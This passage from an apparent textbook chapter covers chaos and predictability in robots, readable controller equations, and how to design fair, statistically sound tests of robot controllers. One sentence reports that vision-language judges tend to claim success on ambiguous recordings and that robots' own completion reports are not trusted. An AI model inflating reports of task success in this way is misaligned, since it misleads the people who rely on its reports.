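When many such events follow one another, errors tend to multiply. Suppose we know the robot's position to within 1 mm and the error doubles every second. The error is 2 mm after one second, 4 mm after two and 1,024 mm, about 1 m, after ten. If we measure the starting position 1,000 times more accurately, the error starts at 0.001 mm. It then takes about 10 s to reach 1 mm and another 10 s to reach 1 m, so the better measurement delays a 1 m error by only 10 s.

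The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures this growth. If E₀ is a very small error at the start, the error after t seconds is roughly

E(t) = E₀ · e^(λt)

To calculate λ, we divide the error at each step by the error at the step before, take the natural logarithm of this ratio, and average the logarithms over a long run. Dividing this average by the length of a step in seconds gives λ per second. An error that doubles every second gives λ = ln 2, or about 0.69 per second. A system is chaotic if λ is positive. It may follow exact rules with no randomness, but people can predict it only for a limited time, called the prediction horizon. If we can tolerate an error of size D, the horizon is ln(D/E₀)/λ, where E₀ is the starting error. Better measurement extends the horizon only a little because E₀ appears only inside the logarithm.

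A real robot's wheels also slip, and its sensors give slightly different readings of the same wall. These add new errors throughout the run, so even if we knew the robot's starting position perfectly, we could not predict its movements indefinitely.

Errors can also shrink. The robot in the previous section that moves a fifth of the way back to its line at each step has a negative exponent, ln 0.8, or about −0.22 per step. If we start it 1 mm to one side, only about 0.1 mm of that difference remains after ten steps. Engineers design many controllers to shrink errors, including the simple one that drives each joint of π0.7's arms towards its target. The same robot can shrink some errors and amplify others. Its joints may settle within a fraction of a millimetre of every commanded position, while a tiny change in the picture determines which of two carrots it picks up first.

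Averages are often predictable even when individual paths are not. Nobody can predict where a robot vacuum cleaner that bounces off the furniture will be in ten minutes, but it may cover about the same share of the floor every day, which is often what the owner cares about. That share is only predictable while the surroundings stay much the same, and closing a bedroom door will change it.

### Estimating predictability from a robot's path

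Nehmzow and Walker tried to measure the exponent of a real robot. They filmed a small wheeled robot from above in a square arena and recorded its position every 250 ms. In one experiment it followed the wall for 54 minutes. In another it moved around the arena for 109 minutes, avoiding obstacles, under a program they called a billiard ball.

A camera image does not give the robot's full state, which also includes its speed, its direction and any numbers stored in its program. Researchers can partly recover the missing information by combining the current position with several earlier ones, since two positions a moment apart contain information about speed. Floris Takens proved in 1981 that, for a system without randomness, enough delayed measurements of one quantity are generally sufficient to tell the system's states apart. An analysis program can then search the recording for pairs of moments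 when the robot was in almost the same state and measure how quickly the paths separated afterwards. Averaging over many such pairs gives an estimate of λ.

Nehmzow and Walker got about 0.1 per second for wall following and 0.3 per second for the billiard ball. They took this to mean a longer prediction horizon for wall following, but did not put a number on it. With the formula above and a tolerance of 1 m, the horizons would be:

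| Error in the starting position | Error doubles every second (λ = 0.69/s) | Billiard-ball program (0.3/s) | Wall following (0.1/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 10 s | 23 s | 69 s |
| 0.001 mm | 20 s | 46 s | 138 s |

These times are rough. An error can't grow larger than the arena, so its growth slows well before it reaches that size. The exponent is also an average over the whole run, but the robot may be much easier to predict in the open than near a corner. Ziehmann (2000) considers such averages of limited use for judging a particular forecast, and Kennel finds exponents for the current stretch of the path more relevant. Wheel slip and other random disturbances also separate paths, and their effects are difficult to distinguish from chaos in a recording. Jaeger's method, in *Identification of Behaviors in an Agent's Phase Space* (1995), allows for randomness from the start and describes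 a run as a sequence of patterns to which the robot's recorded motion keeps returning.

Nehmzow and Walker also put an obstacle in the arena, first in the centre and then off-centre. The exponent with the billiard-ball program was about 0.3 per second each time. They concluded that the program influences a robot's behaviour far more than the environment does, and hoped that people might one day design control programs without trial and error.

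This is at most weak evidence against the need to study the surroundings. The three environments were the same square arena with at most one obstacle added, and the paper gives rounded exponents without a margin of error. More importantly, the exponent measures only how fast paths separate. A robot that has to drive around a post takes different paths from one in an empty arena, even if errors grow equally fast in both. Nehmzow and Walker attribute the low exponent for wall following partly to the wall, which keeps bringing the robot back to the same track. Their result suggests that some summaries of behaviour carry over from one room to another, and an experimenter can look for these.

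### Readable equations for crossing a doorway

Nehmzow and his colleagues also tried to describe robots with equations people can read. They used NARMAX, a method developed by Stephen Billings and others at the University of Sheffield. It expresses an output, such as the robot's turning speed, as a sum of terms made from current and past sensor readings and sometimes past outputs. One term might be a reading multiplied by 0.3, and another the product of two readings. A program estimates how much each term contributes and drops those that contribute little.

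Akanyeti, Rañó and colleagues applied this to a round robot, 60 cm wide, that had to drive through a 1 m gap (*An Application of Lyapunov Stability Analysis to Improve the Performance of NARMAX*, 2009). A hand-written program drove the robot through from 23 starting positions while a computer recorded the laser distance readings and the turning speed. The researchers averaged the laser readings within 11 sectors and fitted a 49-term equation that calculated the turning speed from these averages. When this equation steered the robot, the robot got through the gap in 20 of 20 trials from the original starting area and in 15 of 16 from outside it.

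An equation with 49 terms is not much easier to understand than a small neural network. So the researchers first converted the laser readings into three quantities: the distance d to the middle of the gap, the angle α between the robot's heading and the direction to the middle, and the angle β between that direction and a line straight through the gap. The new equations were short:

- forward speed = d/40 + 1/10
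- turning speed = β/2 − α/4

They matched the hand-written program perfectly and got the robot through the gap in all 23 trials, although it passed a median of 3.3 cm from the centre. One can see a possible reason for this error by reading them. At the centre of the gap d is 0, but the forward speed is still 0.1, so the robot does not settle there. The researchers replaced the speed with d/K and used a Lyapunov function, the kind of certificate described earlier, to look for a suitable K. In their numerical check, the certificate held from K = 10 upwards. With K = 10 the robot drives more slowly over the last 1.3 m and has more time to straighten out. It got through in all 32 trials, passing a median of 1.3 cm from the centre. It also drove through two gaps in a row, 70 and 80 cm wide, with a median error of about 1.4 cm.

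These equations describe only the controller, so Akanyeti and colleagues fitted three more, which predict the next values of d, α and β from the current ones and the robot's commands. Together, the two sets cover the whole loop. In a test, the robot took one real reading at the start and then drove using only predicted readings. It still got through the gap, with a median error of 5.5 cm.

This is about as close as anyone has come to reading a robot together with its surroundings, but the conditions were favourable. The fit was probably perfect because the hand-written program already calculated something like these two formulas. People also chose the three quantities d, α and β, which describe everything that matters about an empty room with one gap, whereas nobody knows of a similarly short list for folding a shirt.

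An earlier experiment shows that success in one place can be misleading. In *Comparing Robot Controllers Through System Identification*, Nehmzow, Akanyeti and colleagues (2006) fitted one equation to a hand-written door-crossing program and another to a person steering the robot by hand. Each equation got the robot through the gap from every starting position in its own training arena, 36 for the first and 41 for the second. From these results alone, the two controllers would look equally good.

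The researchers then changed the arena. With two gaps side by side, the first equation generally drove the robot into the wall between them if it started from the middle. The second equation worked with both gaps but used only the sensors on the robot's right. In a closed arena, it made the robot swing from side to side near corners and bump into them. When the researchers gave both equations the same recorded sensor readings, their steering commands showed little or no correlation in any of four arenas.

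The comparison does not show which of the original controllers was better, because the training arenas, driving speeds and sensor inputs all differed. The second equation reproduced how a person drove the robot in one arena, and a person would not normally steer a robot into a corner. Training by imitation can fail in the same way when the robot reaches situations that the demonstrator avoided.

### Should people study robots like animals?

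If neither the weights nor a success record from one room is enough, people have to study robots by observation and experiment, as they study animals. The argument that AI is partly a natural science is old. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, called computer science an empirical discipline in which each new program is an experiment. But it also said that programs are not black boxes, because people design them and can look inside. A few runs and a look at the code are therefore enough to show that a program has a flaw, without building 100 copies to show it statistically.

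Newell and Simon's advice is good for hand-written programs, which don't need large samples because inspecting the program after a few runs shows what went wrong. Inspecting a learned controller's weights does not usually explain what went wrong in a few runs, which is a reason to test it on a large sample.

Simon (1993) returned to the subject in a talk that criticised the journal *Artificial Intelligence* for publishing more and more theorems and fewer studies of working programs. He argued that most knowledge about machine intelligence had come from building programs and observing how they performed. In his view, the field resembles molecular biology or geophysics more than mathematics, and there are no "Three Laws of Motion" of AI. The verifiers described earlier do not contradict him, because they prove properties of one network at a time, and his doubt was that a few simple formulas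 could capture how such systems behave in general.

In *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), 23 researchers from computer science, biology, economics and other fields proposed a scientific discipline for this work. They pointed out that most people who study AI systems also build them, and that builders rarely have training in experimental methods or sampling. They organised the new field around four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen had asked about animal behaviour. The table applies these questions to a bird's song and to an imaginary laundry robot that keeps dropping sleeves.

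| Question | Bird's song | Possible answer for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: what produces the behaviour now? | Longer days change the bird's hormones | The arm hides the sleeve from the camera |
| Development: how did this individual acquire it? | It copied an older bird | Few demonstrations included long sleeves |
| Function: what keeps the behaviour in existence? | Singing attracts mates | The robot folds enough shirts that customers keep buying it |
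| Evolution: what did it inherit from predecessors? | Its ancestors already sang | The developer reused a camera layout from an older model |

All four answers can be true at once, and they suggest different remedies, such as another camera or more demonstrations. Mechanism and development are the most useful for predicting what a particular robot will do. Function and evolution have more to do with companies and markets, and help explain why many robots share a weakness.

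The comparison with animals has limits. Rahwan and colleagues warn against treating machines too much like people or animals, since machines may behave in ways that no living thing does. Also, what a biologist learns about herring gulls will normally still be true of next year's gulls, whereas a company can replace a robot's weights overnight, and earlier experiments may then no longer apply. Rahwan and colleagues note that a software update can spread one change in behaviour to millions of driverless cars at once, which no animal species can do.

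### What an experimenter has and a biologist lacks

In other ways, robots are much easier to study. Nehmzow, in *Modelling and Analysis of Agent Behaviour*, recommends them to life scientists because they perceive and act as animals do, but researchers can change their programs and bodies.

An experimenter can copy a controller exactly, whereas even inbred mice differ from each other. A rat that has run through a maze may also remember it the next time. If a controller's weights stay fixed, the experimenter can clear its internal state between trials and test the same controller in a hundred kitchens without worrying about the order. The experimenter can also save the random numbers that go into π0.7's commands and reuse them.

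Only the software can be copied and reset. Two robots with identical network weights have different wear in their gears, and after a carrot-peeling trial someone has to put another unpeeled carrot in the same place. The 1,800 bits that configured Thompson's circuit produced a worse result when loaded a few millimetres away on the same chip.

A computer can record every sensor reading, every command and every intermediate number in the network, which no biologist can do for a whole brain. But the recording includes only what the sensors picked up about the surroundings. If the robot dropped a glass because the table was greasy, the recording may contain no trace of the grease.

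Developers also have the training data. If a robot drops long sleeves, they can count how many demonstrations included long sleeves. If the network is small, they can also add some of these demonstrations, retrain it and see whether the problem disappears. A biologist can't raise an adult bird again under different conditions. Outsiders often can't check or change a robot's training either, because companies keep the data secret. Rahwan and colleagues say that researchers can observe only the inputs and outputs of many commercial systems, and that those who probe these systems may break the terms of service and face legal action.

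An experimenter who has the controller's weights and a recording of a trial can alter the picture from any moment and calculate what the controller would have commanded instead. For example, they could remove a red mug from a single frame and see whether the controller would still have commanded a reach to the left. This can reveal what a command depended on, but not how the trial would have ended, because a different command would have changed every later picture. Finding that out requires putting the objects back and running the robot again.

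## Turning a question about behaviour into a fair test

Resetting the objects and repeating a robot trial consistently is difficult. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a public test site where outside developers can connect their controllers to ten robots. It reports that a controller's success rate on the same task, with the same objects, can change from 0% to 100% between tests. Chance explains some of this variation, but much of it comes from how people set up and run the trials. The right safeguards depend on what the test is meant to establish.

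### Six kinds of claim

Suppose a company says that its robot loads dishwashers. It could mean several things, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| It can happen | The robot can load a wine glass | One trial, filmed without cuts and with nobody steering |
| It happens this often | It loads 90% of glasses without breaking them | Many trials in kitchens like those where it will work, all of them counted |
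| A does better than B | The new version breaks fewer glasses than the old one | Trials of both versions under the same conditions |
| It depends on X | It breaks more glasses in dim light | Trials that differ only in the light |
| It works by mechanism M | It finds a glass by the reflections on the rim | Changing the reflections, or the part of the network that responds to them, and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted |
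| It never happens | It never closes the door on a hand | A proof whose assumptions hold in the kitchen |

People often use evidence for one claim about a robot's behaviour to support a different claim. A film of a robot loading a wine glass proves that it can, but not how often it succeeds, because the company may have filmed forty attempts and published the best. A new version of the robot may break fewer glasses than the old one and still break a third of them. No number of trials can prove that the robot will never do something, though a single trial can disprove it.

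A claim about how often something happens must also specify the operating conditions, meaning which situations it covers and how frequent each one is. Suppose the robot succeeds with 95% of tumblers and 40% of wine glasses. In a home where one glass in ten is a wine glass and the rest are tumblers, it succeeds with 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5% of glasses. In a bar where half are wine glasses, it succeeds with 67.5%. The controller is the same in both places, so "the robot's success rate" has no meaning unless the place is specified. Testers should therefore start by listing the rooms, objects, lighting and instructions that the claim covers.

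### Deciding beforehand what counts as success

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recall a trial that three of them watched together. A robot poured ice from a cup into a sink. It then hesitated, moved the cup around above the table for a few seconds, put it down and tipped it over. Two of the researchers thought the trial had failed, and the third thought it had succeeded.

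If the criterion is that the robot pours the ice into the sink, the third researcher was right. Kress-Gazit and colleagues prefer a longer criterion, which also requires all the ice to end up in the sink and the cup to be back on the table without having tipped over. They recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the criterion before the trials and that somebody else apply it, because this makes gaps in the wording easier to notice. People who settle doubtful cases afterwards may favour the controller they like.

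Researchers rarely use the same criterion for success. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on robot hands with several fingers. Of these, 98 state a criterion for success, and no two state the same one. In one paper, a grasp succeeds if the hand holds the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds. In another, half a second in simulation is enough. A success rate of 80% under the first criterion may be a greater achievement than 95% under the second.

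For long tasks, testers can add milestones, which are yes/no questions about steps on the way. Yakefu and colleagues give points for each one. In a drawer-opening task, a robot gets 2 points for reaching the drawer, 3 for turning the gripper towards the handle, 4 for pulling the drawer open and 1 for returning to its starting position, which isn't required for success. Over 30 tasks, their best controller succeeded in 43% of trials but earned 62% of the points. The total can make a controller look better than it is, since a robot can get half the points without opening the drawer. The answers for each milestone are more useful because they show where the robot gets stuck.

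Developers would like a vision-language model to answer these questions by judging from a recording whether the robot succeeded. According to the survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), such models tend to report success when the evidence is ambiguous. The survey recommends that, at a minimum, a person judge the physical outcome and ignore the robot's own report that it has finished. Published accuracy figures for automatic judges are also hard to generalise. *FailBench* (2026), which compares 13 judges on recordings from 14 sources, notes that earlier evaluations each used a single source.

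### Rules that a computer can score

A computer can check some requirements from the robot's recorded measurements, without human judgement. Signal temporal logic is a language for writing such requirements. It combines comparisons such as "height above 0.25" with logical words ("and", "not", "if … then") and words for time ("always", "eventually", "until"). For example, an engineer can require that if the left arm drops a spatula, the right arm picks it up within 10 seconds.

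Kress-Gazit and colleagues applied it to a robot arm that pushes a bowl of artificial fruit across a table. They wanted the arm to stay off the table while it pushed. A sensor on the arm gave a contact signal of about 20 when the arm touched nothing and more than 500 when it touched something, and the joint angles gave the height z of the end of the arm. The rule was:

always (contact > 100 → z > 0.25)

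The arrow means "if … then", so whenever the arm is touching something, its height must be above 0.25. A computer can tell whether a trial kept this rule, and can also calculate by how much:

1. At each moment, it calculates how far the contact signal is below 100, which is 100 − contact, and how far the height is above 0.25, which is z − 0.25.
2. It takes the larger of the two, because an "if … then" rule holds if the condition is false or the consequence is true.
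3. It takes the smallest of these values over the whole trial, because the rule must always hold.

A positive score means that the robot kept the rule, and a negative one that it broke it. With invented heights, the calculation at the worst moment of three trials looks like this:

| Trial | Contact | z | 100 − contact | z − 0.25 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm never touches the bowl | 20 | 0.40 | 80 | 0.15 | 80 |
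| Arm pushes at a safe height | 500 | 0.27 | −400 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Arm pushes too low | 500 | 0.22 | −400 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The real trials, with six controllers, formed the same groups. Some scored near 80 and the others near 0, some of these slightly negative. The highest-scoring trials were ones where the arm missed the bowl altogether, as happened nine times with one controller. Those trials kept the rule but failed at the task. Averaging the scores would also be a mistake, because a score of 80 is a difference in the contact signal and a score of 0.02 is a difference in height.

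Adding "eventually the bowl is in the target area" would catch the misses, but the computer would need the bowl's position. A simulator always has it, whereas a real robot needs a camera and a program to recognise the bowl, and that program can make mistakes. The formula is a specification like those verifiers use, but this calculation checks it only for the recorded trial.

### The same start for every controller

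Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two shirt-folding controllers by running each one five times from each of five starting layouts. Controller A succeeded in 18 of 25 trials and controller B in 20 of 25. Both succeeded every time on three of the layouts. On the other two, A succeeded in 3 of 10 trials and B in 5 of 10.

If a tester had happened to run A on two easy layouts and B on the two hard ones, A would have scored 100% and B 50%. With the layouts swapped, B would have scored 100% and A 30%. Either result would have looked decisive, but most of the gap would have come from where the shirts lay.

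The researchers later rearranged the laboratory and tested A again on four of the same layouts. A had succeeded in 13 of 20 earlier trials on these layouts, but now it failed all eight, including those on two layouts where it had never failed before. Because the shirts were in the same positions as before, the researchers could rule out the layout and suspect something else in the room, though they did not find out what. If they had used new layouts, they might have blamed the failures on an unlucky arrangement of the shirts.

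To restore a layout, testers can lay a see-through photograph of it over the live camera picture and move the objects until the two match. Yakefu and colleagues found that this method gave more stable results than having experienced testers place objects from memory. The method doesn't always work. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) dropped five layouts because they couldn't be reproduced reliably. It dropped them before scoring, so the results could not influence the choice.

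Developers who know a fixed set of layouts can also tune a controller to it, although Yakefu and colleagues have not seen this happen. Testers should at least keep the layouts out of the training data. *Mulligan* (2026) tested its method, in which a robot keeps learning from new demonstrations, on 50 starting states that had never been used to collect data.

### Who runs the trials, and in what order

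If testers run one controller in the morning and another in the afternoon, then by the second session the sun has moved, the gripper has worn a little and the testers have had practice. Running the controllers alternately or in random order spreads these changes over both.

Who runs the test can matter even more. Yakefu and colleagues had three groups test the same controllers: the people who had recorded the training demonstrations, newcomers who had only just read the instructions, and the controllers' developers. The developers got the best results. Their object placements seemed random but gradually shifted towards positions where the robot had already succeeded. The newcomers' results varied most, because they did not know how much the positions were supposed to vary and sometimes chose very easy or very hard ones.

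In a blind test, the tester does not know which controller is running. Yakefu and colleagues propose that the tester set up the scene before a computer picks the controller at random. The tester can still choose an easy position, but can't choose which controller benefits from it. The comparison is then fair, but the success rates are not reproducible, because a day of easy setups raises all of them. Blinding can fail if a controller has a recognisable style, such as jerky movements.

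The study of predictive supervision combines most of these precautions. The operator ran five controllers three times each on each of 28 layouts, 420 trials in all, and saw only an anonymous label for each controller. The order of the controllers rotated from layout to layout. The controllers build their commands from random numbers, as π0.7 does, and the researchers gave all five the same numbers. In *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with real and simulated robots, the scoring is also blind. Three people independently score a recording of every trial. The organisers average the scores and publish the videos, and developers can appeal.

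### Reporting the counts and the failures

Only 70 of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey say how many trials a success rate rests on. A rate of 80% could mean 4 trials out of 5 or 400 out of 500, and the second is much stronger evidence. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask for

- the exact criteria for success and for each milestone;
- the number of trials under each condition, as well as percentages;
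- when the trials took place, and whether the testers alternated between controllers;
- the starting conditions, preferably as pictures, and whether they resemble those in the training data;
- a description of the common and the surprising failures, with how often each occurred.

A report should describe how a controller failed as well as how often. In one evaluation, two controllers had to put an energy bar on a wooden tray. In blind trials on ten layouts, controller A succeeded 13 times out of 20 and controller B 14 times, which is no real difference. But in 6 of its 7 failures, A failed to grasp the bar or dropped it too early. B picked up the bar every time, and in its 6 failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar down somewhere else. A developer would repair these two controllers differently, and an owner might mind a dropped bar more than a misplaced one. The success criterion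 also ignored collisions, so a buyer could not learn from either success rate whether the robot knocks things over.

### A large controlled test

Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, followed this kind of protocol on a larger scale. They work at the Toyota Research Institute, as do most of Kress-Gazit's co-authors. They tested whether a controller does a task better if it has first learned many other tasks. They trained one network on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then trained copies of it further on single tasks (fine-tuning). For comparison, they trained networks of the same design from scratch on one task each.

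The researchers ran 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots, 50 for each combination of task, controller and conditions. They grouped the trials into bundles. Within a bundle, all trials shared one starting arrangement, and each controller ran once, in random order. Before each trial, an evaluator who didn't know which controller came next used an image overlay to restore the arrangement. Evaluators still sometimes misplaced an object, left one out or used a similar but wrong one, and the overlay distorted tall objects.

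The evaluators also answered yes/no questions about milestones. The apple-slicing task had 14, from grasping the apple to putting the knife back into its container. To check the answers, other people re-scored about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, including some from earlier rounds. They disagreed with the evaluators about success in 2.31% of cases, or roughly 17 trials, and about individual questions in 6.25%. These rates are low, but re-scoring can't reveal errors that everyone makes, such as reading an ambiguous criterion in the same wrong way.

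The researchers also ran over 47,000 simulated trials, usually 200 for each combination. On 16 simulated tasks from the broad training, they compared the fine-tuned controllers with those trained from scratch, first under the usual conditions and then under a distribution shift, meaning conditions that differ from those in training. For the shift, they changed the lighting, camera settings, and object colours and textures, and added unfamiliar objects to some scenes. In the table, a controller counts as ahead if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

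| Result | Usual conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned controller ahead | 3 tasks | 10 tasks |
| No clear difference | 12 tasks | 5 tasks |
| Controller trained from scratch ahead | 1 task | 1 task |

Most controllers did worse under changed conditions, but the fine-tuned ones kept more of their ability. Someone who tested only under the usual conditions might have concluded that the broad training hardly mattered for these tasks. The table doesn't show how large the fine-tuned controllers' advantage was, and different changes could have produced different counts.

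On one task, turning a cup upside down, fine-tuning lowered the success rate under the usual conditions, from 68.5% for the controller trained from scratch to 33.5% for the fine-tuned one. Recordings showed that in 89 of the fine-tuned controller's 200 trials, the robot had not moved from its starting position when time ran out. This did not happen under changed conditions.

Milestones were most useful on five long tasks that the broad training had not included, such as installing a brake rotor on a bicycle wheel. In trials on real robots, the fine-tuned controller was clearly ahead of the one trained from scratch on two of the five tasks when counting only complete successes, and on four when counting milestones. For setting a breakfast table, the fine-tuned controller reached more milestones with 15% of the demonstrations than the other did with all of them. The controller trained from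 scratch never completed that task.

The rule for ending a trial turned out to matter a great deal. On real robots, the evaluator stopped a trial only when the robot had succeeded, become dangerous or made no progress for a while. The simulator stopped after a fixed time. When the researchers applied the simulator's time limit to the recordings of the real trials, many successes became failures:

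| Task | Controller | Success when the evaluator ended the trial | Success within the simulator's time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a mug the right way up | From scratch | 84% | 46% |
| | Broad training only | 56% | 28% |
| | Fine-tuned | 88% | 50% |
| Put a kiwi in the centre of the table | From scratch | 44% | 20% |
| | Broad training only | 20% | 4% |
| | Fine-tuned | 82% | 70% |

The three controllers rank in the same order under both rules, but an owner who wanted to know how often the robot rights a mug could get 88% or 50% from the same 50 recordings. Barreiros and colleagues consider the comparisons more important than the rates. They aimed for tasks that the robots would complete about half the time, because differences between controllers are easier to see on such tasks than on very easy or very hard ones.

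Two weaknesses remain. Training involves chance, so repeating it with the same data and program can produce a better or worse controller, and the statistics do not account for this. The researchers also discovered after the trials that an error in their code had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Correcting it in a smaller simulated test made little difference under the usual conditions and improved the results under changed ones, so the error probably did not cause the broadly trained controllers' advantage.

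### Testing in places nobody controls

The Toyota study covered eight real tasks on one institute's robots. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) gave up standard tasks and scenes to get more variety. Its evaluators worked at seven universities, all with the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, a central computer assigned them two of seven controllers at random, without revealing which. They chose where to put the robot and what to ask of it, ran one controller, restored the scene and ran the other. They scored each controller's progress from 0 to 100, said which they preferred and explained why. They often preferred one controller even when both had the same score, for example because it moved more confidently.

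Only the two trials in a pair need to match, so nobody has to rebuild a Montreal kitchen in Texas. But since each pair has its own scene, the researchers need a way to combine the preferences into one ranking. A common method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives every controller a strength θ and assumes that

probability that evaluators prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Equal strengths give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded preferences. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to allow for tasks of different difficulty, because a pair of trials reveals little about the controllers if the task is so hard that both fail.

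To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five controllers in every scene, which made 4,284 trials across 612 scenes and seven controllers. The ranking from the pairs matched the ranking from all these trials more closely than the ranking from a conventional test did, which had used 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per controller. About 100 pairs were enough for a good ranking. However, the comparison favours the pairs because they came from the same scenes and evaluators as the full set. It shows that pairs can replace exhaustive testing in those scenes, but it is weaker evidence that they predict which controller would do best in a home, since the evaluators did not choose scenes to represent homes.

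Atreya and colleagues did not test what happens if RoboArena's evaluators deliberately give false answers. RoboArena also can't easily show why one controller wins. If the table, light and objects all change between pairs, nobody can tell which of them caused a failure, so Atreya and colleagues recommend smaller controlled tests for that purpose. A controlled test such as Toyota's can isolate a cause and detect smaller differences, but its results may not hold in rooms or on tasks the researchers did not include.

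Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both designs in *RoboColosseum*. In the open track, paid operators made 5,699 blind comparisons of controllers that had not been trained for the tasks, at 124 sites including homes, food courts and factories. In the other track, the team fine-tuned each controller on the same 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site, and tested it there on fixed tasks. The open ranking predicted the ranking after fine-tuning poorly, and on all three types of robot used in both tracks, some controllers changed places substantially. The tracks differ in training as well as in scenes, so this does not show that either ranking is wrong. But a factory that plans to fine-tune a controller on its own task should not choose one by its open ranking.

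## How many trials a measurement or comparison needs

A controller may succeed in 7 of 10 trials on Monday and 9 of 10 on Tuesday even though neither the robot nor the room has changed. Blinding and matched layouts make a comparison fair, but they do not remove this chance variation. Testers can reduce it by running more trials or by getting more information from each one.

### The range behind a success rate

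Suppose every trial succeeds with the same probability p, and no trial affects another. The probability of exactly s successes in n trials is then

P(s) = n! / (s! (n − s)!) · p^s · (1 − p)^(n − s)

If a controller succeeds with probability p in each of n independent trials, its number of successes follows the binomial distribution. With p = 0.8 and ten trials, it succeeds exactly 8 times only 30% of the time. It succeeds in all ten trials 11% of the time and in 6 or fewer 12% of the time. The share of successes has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), here about 13 percentage points. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many trials, because n is under a square root.

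In practice we know s and n and want to know p. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions of the whole test, covers the true value 95% of the time. The Wilson interval contains every p for which the observed share is at most 1.96 standard deviations away from p:

|s/n − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 10 successes in 10 trials, the left side is 1 − p. Squaring both sides and solving for p gives p ≥ 10/(10 + 1.96²) = 0.72, so the interval runs from 0.72 to 1. A controller that succeeds in all ten trials could therefore still fail more than a quarter of the time. A simpler textbook formula uses the observed share instead of p under the square root. After ten successes, it gives a standard deviation of 0 and an interval from 1 to 1, which wrongly implies that the controller never fails. The Wilson interval is also an approximation, and the stricter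 Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 0.69.

In general, with z = 1.96, the ends of the Wilson interval are

(s + z²/2 ± z · √(s(n − s)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

For a success rate of 80%, this gives:

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 of 500 | 76% to 83% |

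Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p was before the trials, and updates it with the results to get a posterior. Under a uniform prior, every p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After s successes and f failures, the plausibility of each p is then proportional to p^s(1 − p)^f, and the posterior average of p is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Ten successes in ten trials give an average of 0.92, and the middle 95% of the posterior runs from 0.72 to almost 1, nearly the same as the Wilson interval. A posterior has the advantage of giving probabilities for p directly, if we accept the prior.

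### Is the better score the better controller?

Kress-Gazit and colleagues had two robot arms flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. Controller A succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and controller B in 11 of 17 (65%). With uniform priors, the probability that B is better is still about 0.11.

With nearly the same success rates, more trials can make a comparison much more certain. If controller A succeeds in 5 of 6 trials and controller B in 6 of 9, the probability that B is better is about 0.28. If A succeeds in 150 of 180 trials and B in 110 of 170, that probability is below 1 in 10,000.

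A conventional significance test of the original counts gives a p-value of about 0.21. If the two controllers were equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear in roughly one comparison in five. The difference is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level. But a developer who must choose one today should still pick A if both cost the same.

Detecting a large difference between controllers takes few trials. A third controller succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials, and 18 trials of A are plenty to show that A is better.

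### Planning the number of trials

Before a comparison, testers can calculate how many trials they need to detect a difference that matters to them. They have to choose two error rates. One is the probability of declaring a difference when there is none, usually 5%. The other is the probability of missing a real difference, often 20%. Statisticians call the remaining 80% the power of the test. The number of trials for each controller is then roughly

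n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For true success rates of 70% and 80%, this gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290. Together, the two controllers need 580 trials. At three minutes for each trial and reset, that is 29 hours of work.

| True success rates | Trials needed for each controller |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
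| 60% and 80% | 79 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 |

Few papers come close to these numbers. Abuelsamen found 39 papers on robot hands that report how many real trials they ran per task or condition. The most common number was 10 and the median was 15. The Toyota study described earlier used 50, enough to reliably detect a gap of about 28 percentage points if both controllers succeed around half the time. According to Abuelsamen, the Toyota researchers warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

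If two controllers have true success rates of 70% and 80%, a test with 20 trials each will find a significant difference only about one time in ten. The observed gap must be around 30 points to be significant, so a significant result will overestimate the true 10-point gap about threefold. If journals and conferences prefer clear winners, published gaps from small tests will be too large on average.

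*ChunkTrust* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains both a weak and a strong comparison. Its method lets a robot vary how many commands of a chunk it executes before looking at the scene again. On four household tasks with a real robot, the average score rose from 50.4% to 57.5%, with 60 trials of each method, 15 per task. If these had been success rates, detecting a difference of this size would have taken about 770 trials of each method. They were scores for partial progress, which usually vary less, but even with a standard deviation of only 30 points, about 280 trials of each method would have been needed. In simulation, success rose from 56.7% to 63.5% over 2,000 trials of each method across 50 tasks. Chance alone would give that difference a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, so the improvement is well established in simulation but not on the real robot.

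### Pairing

If both controllers run once on each layout, testers can compare them layout by layout. Suppose they use 50 layouts with these invented results:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
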